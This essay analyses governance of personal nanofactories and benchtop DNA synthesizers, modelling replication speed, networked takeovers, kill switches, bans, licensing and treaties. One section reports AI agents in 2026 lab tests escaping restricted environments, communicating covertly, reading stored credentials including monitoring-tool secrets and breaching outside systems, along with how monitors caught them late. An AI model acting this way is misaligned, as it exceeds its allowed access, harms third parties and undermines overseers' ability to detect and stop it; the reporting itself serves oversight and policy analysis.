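Under rules tied to federal grants, a university would lose funding if it bought an unscreened machine, but a private buyer with no federal funding would lose nothing. The person most likely to misuse a synthesizer may well be a private buyer of this kind.

Britain published screening guidance in October 2024 that covers manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers as well as companies that sell DNA, but it is voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with binding rules on the sale of synthetic DNA and synthesis equipment that could be misused. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal before it can become law.

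All three governments have included the machines in policies that began with central suppliers. That is sensible, but screening built into a machine has to withstand more than a supplier's screening does. A supplier that rejects an order still has the DNA synthesizer in its own building, while a benchtop machine has to keep rejecting sequences for years in a laboratory that the manufacturer may never visit. There is no evidence yet from these policies that a machine can do this when its owner is determined to get around the screening.

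### What changes when the machine can copy itself

A person who bypasses the built-in restrictions on a 3D printer or a DNA synthesizer has unlocked only that one machine. They can publish instructions, but everyone who follows them needs their own machine and enough skill to repeat the work.

If one owner in 1,000 defeated the locks on 3 million printers, there would be 3,000 unlocked printers, and the locks would still prevent the other 99.9% from making guns. If nanofactory locks were defeated at the same rate, the result would be disastrous, because one unlocked machine could make more unlocked machines for people with no technical skill.

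## How far and how fast a breach would spread

Once somebody had an unlocked nanofactory, the breach could spread if the machine built others for new owners. Each copy would take energy, material and somebody to put it in a building. The breach could also spread if an intruder took control of machines that people had already installed. That may need only software, so it could reach every machine on a network in a day.

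### How quickly copies could multiply

At 48 kW, the most that a typical American house can supply, Phoenix's machine would need about 27 hours to copy itself. If each copy started work immediately in a house of its own, one machine would become a million in 20 doublings, or about 23 days:

| Time | Machines | Power | Roughly equal to |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Start | 1 | 48 kW | One house at its limit |
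| 11 days | 1,024 | 49 MW | 38,000 average homes |
| 16 days | 16,384 | 790 MW | A large power station |
| 19 days | 131,072 | 6.3 GW | 1.3% of average US demand |
| 23 days | 1,048,576 | 50 GW | A tenth of average US demand |

A round million machines would draw 48 GW, which is more than Britain uses on average.

The local electricity company might notice the first machine. A transformer on an American utility pole typically serves several houses and can handle 25 to 50 kW, so one machine at full power could overload it. But the engineer sent to repair it would probably suspect a fault or a cannabis grower. National grid operators would take longer to notice, because their demand forecasts are often wrong by a percent or two. If the machines were scattered across the United States, they might not stand out until they drew 5 to 10 GW, on about day 19 or 20. There would be a million machines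 about three days later.

Such fast growth would be very hard to organise. In the final 27 hours, half a million new households would have to receive a machine, and the existing owners would need the propane from about 700,000 barbecue cylinders unless they had piped gas. Keeping the copies in one home would avoid the deliveries, but they would have to share one electricity connection, so the household could add only about 26 machines a month, however many it already had.

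If finding a new owner and setting up each copy took a week, the number of machines would double about every eight days, and reaching a million would take more than five months. If owners ran their machines at 2 kW to avoid attention, reaching a million would take about 18 months, even with instant deliveries. Together, those million machines would draw only 2 GW.

A more efficient machine would be faster and harder to notice. If it used a hundredth as much energy, household wiring would no longer limit it, and it could copy itself in the nine to twelve hours that Phoenix's cycle time implies. One machine could become a million in eight to ten days, and together they would draw no more than about 1.5 GW.

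To stop the number of unlocked machines from growing, police would have to seize half of them in every doubling period. On the 27-hour schedule, that means about 500 seizures in 27 hours on day 11 and about 65,000 on day 19. The towns around Vancouver took roughly five years to carry out 2,800 inspections for cannabis. If deliveries slowed each doubling to eight days, police would have a much better chance, provided they started while there were only hundreds of machines.

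An attacker who captured a central plant would not need to find new owners. A plant that made 100 tonnes of goods a day could build a million nanofactories in 94 days. But until the attacker shipped them, police would have only one site to seize.

### Replicators that need no factory

Free-living replicators would not need houses, owners or an electricity grid. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) estimated that the simplest one would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. He calculated that, if nothing slowed them down, its descendants could use up the carbon in all living things in about two hours.

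Replicators released in one place and carried by the wind would take about a month to cover the Earth. An attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to 40 minutes, so distance gives little protection against a well-prepared attack.

Waste heat is a stronger limit. Freitas assumed that replicators would release about 100 million joules for each kilogram they built, a fifth of the figure for Phoenix's nanofactory. If they multiplied slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, which he considered near the threshold for immediate detection, they would need about 20 months to finish. Faster replicators would produce more heat and be detected sooner. Limiting the average surface temperature to 27°C would lengthen the last 17 doublings from half an hour to about seven months.

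Greater efficiency would weaken this protection, just as it would make a home nanofactory harder to find. At 100,000 joules per kilogram, the last doubling could take about 17 minutes without boiling the water in living things. Freitas knew of no design this efficient. He expected early replicators to be at most slightly more efficient than natural enzymes, which have evolved for billions of years.

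His most worrying case is "gray dust", airborne replicators that would run on sunlight and take their carbon from the air. They could block out the sun in two days. Instruments that measure sunlight could detect the first 1% of dimming, but only about three and a half hours before complete darkness. Much better particle monitors might detect a hundred-millionth of the final amount of dust, which at the same growth rate would give about 14 hours' warning. The two-day figure excludes the dust's travel time, so it applies only if somebody released the dust in many places.

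Freitas proposed removing the dust with extremely fine nets carried by tiny machines that could not copy themselves. A million launch sites would each send up 88 kg of these machines, and one sweep of the atmosphere would take about a day. Three and a half hours' warning would help little unless the nets were ready beforehand. The dust would eventually stop multiplying exponentially, which would let defenders catch up, but only after it had blocked the sun and left the world dark.

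Freitas and Merkle report that Bill Joy called a global defence of this kind "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". An intruder who took control of the launch sites would have machines designed to operate everywhere on Earth, so preparing for one kind of breach could make another more damaging.

Free-living replicators would behave the same way whether somebody built them at home or in a factory. The location could affect the chance of stopping the project before release, but containing the replicators afterwards would depend on monitoring the environment and having defences ready.

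### When many machines share one weakness

A takeover can spread much faster than copying because the machines are already in place. How far it spreads depends on what they have in common. Consider a million nanofactories:

| Arrangement | Average loss per year | Most years | Worst case |
|---|---:|---|---|
| One controller, with a 1% yearly chance of takeover | 10,000 machines | None | All of them, about once a century |
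| Independent machines, each with a 1% yearly chance | 10,000 machines | 9,800 to 10,200 | Almost never much more than 10,000 |
| Separate machines with the same software, and a 1% yearly chance that somebody exploits a flaw in all of them | 10,000 machines | None | All of them, about once a century |

The average loss is the same, so the best arrangement depends on how many machines a catastrophe would take. If it took 100,000 machines working together, a catastrophe would be almost impossible with independent machines, while a shared controller or shared software would leave a 1% chance of one each year. If a single machine were enough, independent machines would be the worst arrangement, because intruders would control about 10,000 of them every year, and each one would give the intruders a chance to start building unlocked copies.

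Using several kinds of software would be a compromise. If ten kinds each ran on 100,000 machines and each had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing at least one group of machines that year would be about 10%, and the chance of losing all ten would be negligible. But the benefit would disappear if all ten programs shared a faulty component.

Machines in separate homes can still share a weakness. A central permission system like Phoenix and Treder's would connect every household to one controller. Unlocked machines might have no controller, but many of their owners would probably download the same popular design program. Central plants run by different companies could also share a weakness if the companies bought their control software from the same supplier.

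Networked 3D printers have already had problems of this kind. Bambu Lab, a Chinese manufacturer, sends instructions to its customers' printers through an online service. In August 2023, a fault in that service, not an intruder, made some printers start jobs while nobody was watching. Some printed on top of an object still in the machine, and some were damaged.

In February 2024, owners of printers made by Anycubic, another Chinese company, found that an intruder had left a file on their machines warning of a security flaw and advising them to disconnect from the internet. The intruder claimed to have reached more than 2.9 million devices, which looks high beside the Associated Press's later estimate of more than 3 million printers of all makes worldwide. Even so, the intruder had remotely reached printers in many private homes.

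The intruder only left a warning, and a 3D printer still needs its owner to load plastic and remove what it prints. A nanofactory with piped feedstock would need less help from its owner, especially if its products could move by themselves.

### How long breaches went unnoticed in 2026

The harm from a takeover would depend on how soon somebody noticed it. In mid-2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into other organisations' computers during internal tests at OpenAI. They ran on OpenAI's own research systems, which had security staff and detailed records, so the conditions were closer to those in a central plant than in a private home.

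One target was Hugging Face, a company whose website is used to share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the agents' unauthorised communication to 12 May. One of the company's teams noticed some of it in late May, but the people handling a related security problem in July did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff decided the test could continue.

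The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI began investigating after another alert on 19 July and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day. By then, 69 days had passed since the first unauthorised message.

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent, but didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility five days later. The organisation under attack recognised the problem before the one that ran the agents, which supports the argument for having independent observers.

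*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack. One agent found a way to get data from Hugging Face, and hundreds were using it within hours. Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's main servers. A discovery can therefore spread through a large group of AI agents in less time than Phoenix's machine would take to copy itself.

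OpenAI took even longer to notice a breach in Australia. On 18 June, one of its agents was researching medical spending when it gained access to non-public files in a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The government said the agent had not accessed individual medical data.

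The warning then reached officials slowly. OpenAI emailed a mailbox meant for security tips from the public, and staff at the agency that runs Medicare saw the message almost 36 hours later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI attributed its month of delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. During a nanofactory takeover, spending a month checking the facts could do as much harm as failing to notice the takeover for a month.

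OpenAI's public list had grown to 19 incidents by October, most of them from May or June, and the company had identified or published them months later, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian report based on a Fortune article. OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations, according to Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models broke into real systems during tests.

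The incidents show that keeping powerful AI systems in a few central laboratories does not ensure prompt detection. But centralisation did make late discovery possible, because OpenAI had kept records of billions of earlier runs and found the Medicare breach by searching them. The owner of an unlocked home nanofactory could delete its records or never make any, so a similar breach in a private house might never be discovered.

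Detection can also improve. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face. In a separate incident in September, the system flagged unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

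The September result is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the July incident to improve its monitoring. Both claims come from the company itself. The agents were also fairly easy to catch in one respect, since they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, according to Greenblatt. An AI system that wanted to hide a takeover could be much harder to catch.

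Applied to nanofactories, these delays would have very different consequences. The table assumes that copies run at 48 kW in separate houses and that an intruder runs the captured machines at only 2 kW each:

| Time before anyone responds | Machines descended from one unlocked machine | Output of a million captured machines |
|---|---:|---:|
| 15 minutes | 1 | Less than 4 tonnes |
| 8 days | About 130 | About 2,700 tonnes |
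| 54 days | Over a million, if enough people take them | About 18,500 tonnes |

After 15 minutes, each captured machine would have used only enough energy to make 3.6 grams of product. That could still be dangerous if the product were microscopic, but the machines would not have had time to make many drones or guns. After eight days, police might still be able to find 130 unlocked copies, but the captured machines could already have made enough weapons for an army.

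### Whether a remote switch would help

A remote switch could stop a million machines in minutes without anyone searching a house. OpenAI's experience suggests how useful such a switch could be once somebody recognised the danger. The company began stopping the tests on 19 July, the day it started investigating.

Stopping machines does not contain a breach if people restart them before understanding it. After the agents caused a service to fail in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it and removed their access. This also erased the agents' messages before the security team understood what they were for. By 8 July, the agents had regained internet access and set up a new way to communicate. They entered Hugging Face three days later.

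Attackers would also target the switch. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers used the management network of the satellite company Viasat to disable tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. About 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost their remote connection. A similar attack on nanofactories could shut them all down during a pandemic. An intruder might instead disable the switch and leave the machines running.

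Security tools are attractive to intruders for this reason. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on the company's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. The same intruder could compromise both the monitoring that is supposed to reveal a takeover and the switch that is supposed to end it.

Suppose a network has a 1% yearly chance of a takeover, and a switch would stop nine takeovers out of ten, cutting the yearly chance of an unstopped takeover to 0.1%. If the switch also created a 0.5% yearly chance that somebody would use it to shut down every machine, it would still be worth having unless a shutdown did at least 1.8 times as much harm as an unstopped takeover. A shutdown would probably do less harm than a million machines making weapons, even if households depended on nanofactories for medicine.

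This calculation assumes that the switch still works after the takeover. If the same controller both approves designs and switches machines off, an intruder who captures it gets the switch too. The switch would then fail to stop the intruder and would add the risk of a malicious shutdown. A separate organisation would need to run the switch on separate equipment, and the switch should be able to stop machines but not start them.

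Another possibility is to make each machine stop unless it receives fresh permission every day. An intruder then could not keep the machines running by cutting their connection to the controller. At 48 kW, Phoenix's machine could make about 8 kg of products in a day, less than the 9.4 kg needed to copy itself. If the permission lasted a week, it could make six copies. But a long network failure would stop every machine, and a daily limit would not help against an intruder who had captured the controller and could issue permissions.

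Cutting the electricity to a nanofactory would stop it even if its controller had failed. At a central plant, a few people could do this by hand, without a remote switch that an intruder could take over. Cutting power to millions of homes would also turn off heating and medical equipment, and would not stop nanofactories that had their own solar panels or fuel cells.

The government could instead ask owners to unplug their machines. If 90% of a million owners did so, the remaining 100,000 machines, running at 2 kW each, could still make about 34 tonnes of products a day. Some owners might be away, and others might think the warning was false. Owners who had unlocked their machines on purpose would have the least reason to cooperate, and no remote switch would reach the copies they had made.

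## Governance options for personal fabricators compared

Once people began copying unlocked nanofactories, no remote switch or recall would reach every machine, so a government would have to choose most of its rules before the first one went on sale. It could ban nanofactories, keep them in central plants, license neighbourhood workshops to run them, or allow only locked machines at home. It could also let people own unlocked machines, and either monitor what owners buy and do or rely on defences against any weapons some of them make.

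The table compares these regimes in a single country that enforces its rules honestly:

| Regime | Who decides what to make | What authorities can detect | How they contain a breach | Worst failure | Privacy, access and power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Governments, which allow nothing | Large research projects, but few small ones | Seize illegal machines before they multiply | A secret project has the only nanofactories | Close watch on laboratories; no benefits for anyone; power goes to whoever cheats |
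| Central plants | Operators and their regulators | Odd orders, staff reports, suspicious shipments | Cut the power to a few sites | Somebody captures the plants | Operators know every order; customers wait for deliveries; power is highly concentrated |
| Licensed workshops | Local operators, under a regulator | Odd orders, false records, missing machines | Close the workshop and trace its machines | A machine that can copy itself goes missing | A local operator sees each order; customers make a short trip; the regulator can exclude people |
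| Locked home machines | An approving body | Requests and tampering, before production | Switch machines off remotely | One broken lock leads to unlocked copies, or somebody captures the controller | The controller records everything; most people have access; power lies with the controller |
| Unlocked home machines, monitored | Owners, until police intervene | Heavy use of power or special feedstock; more with cameras | Raid the house | A small weapon goes unnoticed, or rulers abuse the monitoring | Very little privacy; wide access; power lies with whoever watches |
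| Unlocked home machines, with defences | Owners | Mainly attacks already under way | Filters, vaccines and interception | A weapon arrives before its defence | Most privacy; widest access; power is dispersed if the defences are too |

### Whether a ban could work

Bill Joy made the best-known case for a ban in 2000. He thought nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had been hard to build because they took rare materials, secret information or large-scale work, whereas knowledge alone might be enough to misuse the newer technologies. He also thought a defensive shield would be too dangerous, so the option he saw left was "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

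Sean Howard, who edited a disarmament journal, included two draft treaties in his 2002 essay for the Acronym Institute, *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*. The first adapts the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It would allow peaceful nanotechnology, ban weapons made with it, and let countries inspect one another's facilities after reasonable notice. The second would ban all engineering of atoms and molecules. A new Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology would run a worldwide verification system, and countries would have to accept challenge inspections of suspicious sites.

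Howard's best argument is that if governments wait until the dangers are clear, too many companies and armies may depend on the technology for anyone to stop it. As a precedent, he cites the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who urged the United States in 1949 not to develop the hydrogen bomb. The precedent isn't encouraging, since the United States tested one three years later. In *From the Lab to the Battlefield?*, an article on new kinds of nuclear weapons, André Gsponer supported Howard's call to consider a treaty (Gsponer, 2002).

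The total ban would cover far more than nanofactories. The Foresight Institute objected that, if anyone could enforce it, it would halt almost all scientific and technological progress. A narrower ban would be easier to defend but also easier to evade, which is one of four problems that Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, an updated version of his 2002 study, finds with prohibition:

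- **Definition.** A ban on finished machines would leave most of the preparatory research legal and drive only the last stage underground. A broad one would also catch chip-making and much of biotechnology.
- **Concealment.** Researchers can do early work with computers and microscopes that they often build themselves, so inspectors would have no enrichment plant or unusual chemical to look for.
- **Bureaucracy.** Scientists would need permission for any work close to the forbidden area, which would slow legal research without stopping secret projects.
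- **Perfection.** A ban that stopped 99.999% of research might leave a hostile government with the only nanofactories, and everyone else without defences.

The last point applies strongly to a secret state project but much less to household misuse. A ban that left one government with a nanofactory would still keep the machines out of 100 million homes, replacing a risk from many individuals with a risk from one very powerful owner.

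Freitas uses an example from Reynolds to argue that bans disarm the people who obey them. Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and Germany later fired missiles at London, while Britain fired none at Germany. The example skips the nearly 70 years between the ban and the attacks, and the German rockets came from a large military programme that British hobbyists might never have matched even without the ban.

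In 2000, however, Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on building replicators that could live off the natural environment, though he would have allowed computer simulations of them. Joy had moved closer to him by 2003, when he said governments should do what they could "to give the good guys a head start". A ban on free-living replicators would sacrifice very little, because nanofactories don't need them to make ordinary goods.

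A ban on private ownership would have much greater drawbacks. In *Revolution in a Box* (Cascio, 2006), an interview with the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, Phoenix and Treder say that governments could easily criminalise unrestricted home production but would struggle to prevent it. They think prevention would require rigorous worldwide enforcement, which they call "likely impossible, and certainly oppressive". They expect governments to try criminalising home production without preventing it, which they think would almost certainly be bad policy.

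### Rules that developers write for themselves

Reynolds preferred modest regulation alongside open civilian research. UPI's *Nano research should study consequences* (2002), a news report on the original study, says he also considered open professional conduct necessary for public trust. His model was genetic engineering, where biologists in the 1970s paused their riskiest experiments and met at Asilomar in California to draw up safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health then applied the rules to the research it funded, and many companies followed them voluntarily. Reynolds thinks this worked largely because many people in a profession with shared standards can spot misconduct that officials would miss.

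The Foresight Institute, on whose board Reynolds sat, followed the same model when it drafted guidelines for nanotechnology developers. According to Reynolds, the 2000 version says that replicators must be unable to copy themselves in nature, and that designs should limit their spread and make them traceable. Insurers could offer discounts to organisations that complied.

The Foresight Institute gradually gave governments a larger role in its nanotechnology guidelines. In 2000, it wanted developers to adopt their own controls first and left open whether other controls would be necessary. It later turned the guidelines into scorecards with which companies, professionals and regulators could rate themselves. The sixth version, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), says accepting responsibility for the risks is "not optional". The institute's announcement,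 *Foresight nanotech rd guidelines new version released*, says enforcement would need a mix of practitioners, industry, campaign groups and government.

These guidelines would mostly help people who want to avoid accidents. The biologists at Asilomar worked in known laboratories and needed grants and their colleagues' respect. Someone planning an attack at home needs neither, and won't care about an insurance discount. Reynolds regards abuse as the real problem and says professional ethics would not be enough. In a 2001 article quoted in Foresight Institute's *Finding a rational approach to nanotech opportunities and dangers*, he recommended both reasonable regulation and government policing of abuse.

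One of the guidelines would do more by restricting the capacity to develop molecular manufacturing, whenever possible, to responsible organisations that have agreed to the guidelines. Anyone could receive those organisations' safe products. Applying this to nanofactories would amount to licensing every owner of an unlocked machine.

### Plants, workshops or locked machines at home

Central plants, licensed workshops and locked home machines are hard to rank because each protects against a failure that another makes more likely. Central plants keep customers away from the machines but give their operators enormous power. Locked home machines are useful in more emergencies, but owners can spend months trying to break the locks.

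Reynolds shows how far a government might go to protect a monopoly. Under American nuclear law, some information was secret from the moment anybody thought of it. In 1953, a scientist who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a safe to hold weapons calculations he had done on his own. He no longer had a security clearance, so it was illegal for him to possess them. If nanofactory research followed the same rules, outsiders could hardly check the plants or develop independent defences. Reynolds also worries that officials might reward political supporters with secret medical treatments.

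Licensed workshops would spread this power more widely. If each served 5,000 households, a country of 100 million households would have 20,000 workshops. If each inspector visited two a day, five days a week, 2,000 inspectors could visit every workshop weekly. Visiting every home weekly at the same rate would take 10 million inspectors.

Fewer people would also have time alone with the machines. With three employees each, the workshops would employ 60,000 people. If one employee in a million tampered with a machine each year, the rate assumed earlier for owners of home machines, there would be 0.06 attempts a year instead of 100. To keep the yearly chance of a breach near 1%, a lock and alarm would have to stop about 83% of attempts, compared with 99.99% for home machines.

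That comparison makes workshops look safer than they would be, because criminals would try to bribe or threaten their employees. If this made tampering 100 times as common, the lock would have to stop about 99.8% of attempts. Reynolds expects licences to work about as well as controls on explosives, which determined attackers evade by theft, bribery or blackmail, or by making a bomb from fertiliser. Workshops would still have an advantage over homes, but only if their machines were locked too, because 20,000 unlocked machines in ordinary shops would attract thieves.

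The inconvenience to customers would be modest. They would have to travel, wait their turn and let a local operator see what they ordered. Workshops would appeal least to people who want privacy or live far from one.

### What it would take to watch every owner

Monitoring purchases and electricity use would not be enough to make unlocked home machines safe. A patient owner with an efficient machine and ordinary feedstock could make a small weapon without standing out, so the authorities would have to watch people directly.

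Bostrom describes such a system in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag", a name he meant to sound Orwellian, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag would continuously upload encrypted sound and video for AI systems to interpret. If they detected something suspicious, a human officer would review the recording and could question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom suggests safeguards, such as blurring intimate body parts, hiding people's identities until an investigation needed them, and monitoring the officers.

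He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. Covering 100 million households with 250 million people would cost $35 billion a year. The number of human reviewers would depend mainly on false alarms. If software flagged each person once a year and each review took ten minutes, about 23,000 full-time officers could do the work, but daily flags would require more than 8 million.

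Bostrom presents this as something a society might need if it discovered a sufficiently dangerous technology, and he acknowledges that it could help a despotic government or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. Umbrello and Baum's *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018) warns that an oppressive world government could be extremely hard to remove because it would have no competitors. Atomically precise manufacturing could increase this danger by producing cheap sensors too small for people to notice. In one of their scenarios, a government builds millions of these devices to spy abroad and later uses them at home.

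The same sensors would let citizens watch the authorities, much as people now film police with their phones. Umbrello and Baum could not say whether the overall effect would be good or bad. The effect would depend largely on whether citizens could legally keep and publish their recordings, and whether courts would act on them.

The tags would also work poorly for nanofactories. A camera would show somebody pressing a button on a closed box, and perhaps the name of a file, but not the billions of fabricators at work inside. An AI system that had taken over the machine would not wear a tag. To catch misuse by either a person or an AI, the monitors would also need access to the machine's instructions and a reliable record of what it built. A machine with a trustworthy connection of that kind would already have most of what a locked machine needs, and a locked machine could prevent dangerous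 production without filming anyone's private life.

### Relying on defences

Phoenix and Treder told Cascio that disastrous abuse would be a substantial danger even if only a thousand people or groups had molecular manufacturing. They were not certain the danger would be much worse with a billion.

At the earlier illustrative rate of one attempt a year per 100 million owners, a billion owners would make ten attempts a year, while a thousand would make one every 100,000 years. The two groups would be equally dangerous only if each of the thousand had a 1% chance per year of attempting mass harm. That is implausibly high for ordinary households, but not for governments or armed groups that had fought to get the technology. The argument for wide access is therefore stronger if the alternative is a thousand ruthless owners than if it is a thousand well-inspected workshops.

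Phoenix and Treder also argue that banning open-source designs might do little to reduce weapons but would probably reduce the development of defences. Their argument makes sense for early research, when many people testing ideas could find a flaw or invent a better filter. It is a weaker argument for letting every owner build anything at home, since inventors could publish designs for a workshop to test.

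Freitas expects societies to respond to nanotechnology accidents as they respond to fires, with equipment that ranges from kitchen extinguishers to fleets of aircraft dropping retardant. The comparison is reasonable for accidents, but a deliberate attacker could study the defences for gaps and build many weapons at once. A country that relied on defences alone would need them to meet the 99% target from the earlier example, and it could not know whether they would do so against weapons nobody had yet designed.

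### Combining regimes

Freitas points out that governments already regulate fireworks and explosives according to risk. Anyone can buy a highway flare, professionals need a licence for larger charges, and only the military can have some plastic explosives. A government could treat nanofactories similarly by restricting dangerous functions to inspected plants and letting people make ordinary goods at home.

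The block-fed nanofactory would suit this arrangement, because the plants would do the chemistry themselves and sell only finished blocks. Someone who broke a home machine's lock could assemble forbidden products, but couldn't build a complete nanofactory unless the plants sold blocks containing fabricators. This would address the danger of one breach leading to unlimited copies. The arrangement would not stop people from building weapons out of ordinary parts, and whoever captured the plants could cut off everyone's supply.

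Requiring approval from more than one independent body would reduce the risk of approving a dangerous design through corruption or error. Suppose three bodies each wrongly approve 1% of dangerous designs and wrongly reject 5% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. If one approval is enough, almost 3% of dangerous designs get through, because an attacker can try all three bodies. If all three must agree, only one in a million dangerous designs gets through, but about 14% of harmless designs are rejected. Requiring any two approvals would let through about 0.03% of dangerous designs and reject about 0.7% of harmless ones. Under this rule, someone who controlled one body could not approve a weapon or block other people's inventions alone. Much of this benefit would disappear if all three bodies used the same AI system to check designs.

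Running different software on different machines would limit how many of them a single compromise could affect, but it could also make unlocked copying more likely. In the earlier example of ten kinds of software, the yearly chance that at least one failed was about 10%, and if the machines can copy themselves, one failure is enough to start unlocked copying. A country should therefore diversify software only on machines that cannot make nanofactories, such as block-fed ones.

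Combining block-fed home machines, varied software and approval by two of three bodies would avoid some of the worst failures in the table, but it would make the system more complicated. Supplying the blocks from several competing plants would also make capture harder. The most serious remaining weakness would be that someone could assemble a weapon from harmless-looking parts, so screening and defences would still be necessary.

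### When one country allows unlocked machines

These protections would be much weaker if another country sold unlocked nanofactories to anyone. An attacker could bring the design file home on a hard drive, along with a microscopic fabricator to start production. Customs officers would have almost no chance of finding either. About 40 days later, the attacker could have an unlocked, unlicensed, full-sized machine.

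Nuclear controls have worked better than this, though not perfectly. Umbrello and Baum note that only about ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and they doubt that atomically precise manufacturing would inevitably cause an arms race. The comparison may be too hopeful, however. According to Reynolds, nuclear programmes need large, conspicuous plants, rare materials and specialised equipment, while a nanotechnology programme would be more like a biological one, which is easier to hide.

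Governments might also have military reasons to abandon an agreement. Mark Gubrud argues in an essay for the Foresight Institute that self-replicating production would make a confrontation between roughly equal rivals unstable, because each would feel pressure to start a full-scale military build-up first. If the machines doubled in number twice a day, a country that started five days early would have about 1,000 times as many as its rival, assuming it had stored enough feedstock and power. A country that feared its rival would start early would have good reason to cheat too.

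National restrictions could still prevent impulsive attacks and accidents, and force an attacker to find a foreign supplier, who might be an informant. But they would not justify the claim that only approved designs were in use. That would require nearly every country able to make the first machine to join an agreement and enforce it.

Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, proposes a global regulatory system that would make these technologies safe and share them fairly. Sharing could be important for enforcement because a poor country that received cheap medicines and solar panels from inspected plants would have less to gain from allowing unlocked machines, and more to lose if other members stopped deliveries. This incentive would do little to restrain a government that wanted military power.

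### What inspectors could verify

Declared central plants would be the easiest to inspect. Inspectors could compare feedstock with finished goods, examine production records and monitor the electricity supply. Occasional visits would not be enough, because a plant that made 100 tonnes a day and had a week's notice of an inspection could build about 74,000 nanofactories and ship them out before anyone arrived. Howard's milder treaty would therefore need permanent monitoring equipment or resident inspectors at the plants.

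They could also buy home machines at random and try to unlock them. If 1% of the machines on sale had no working lock, testing 300 would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the share were one in a million, they would have to test about 3 million for the same chance. These tests could catch a manufacturer that routinely ignored the rules, but not one that made a few special machines for its government.

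Verifying the absence of hidden machines and copied files would be much harder. A challenge inspection could confirm a tip about one building, but it could not show that a whole country had no unlocked nanofactories. Inspectors might also leak the technology, since anyone who examined a nanofactory closely enough to certify it might learn how to build one. Howard worried about protecting commercial secrets during inspections, and for nanofactories those secrets would include the means of making weapons.

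Existing treaties would cover only some products. Article 36 (2017), a British weapons-law group, warns that certain nanotechnologies could blur the line between conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction, and that metal-free guns and miniature weapons might evade current verification methods. Umbrello and Baum suggest new treaties modelled on the autonomous weapons talks. Countries began those talks in 2014 and were still negotiating more than a decade later, while an unlocked nanofactory could spread across a continent in months.

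Umbrello and Baum also expect atomically precise manufacturing to produce better sensors for detecting biological and chemical weapons. These could help inspectors find a dangerous product even when they had missed the machine that made it. The sensors would have to be in place before the first violation, so while nanofactories were still under development, governments would need to agree on where to put them and who could see the results.
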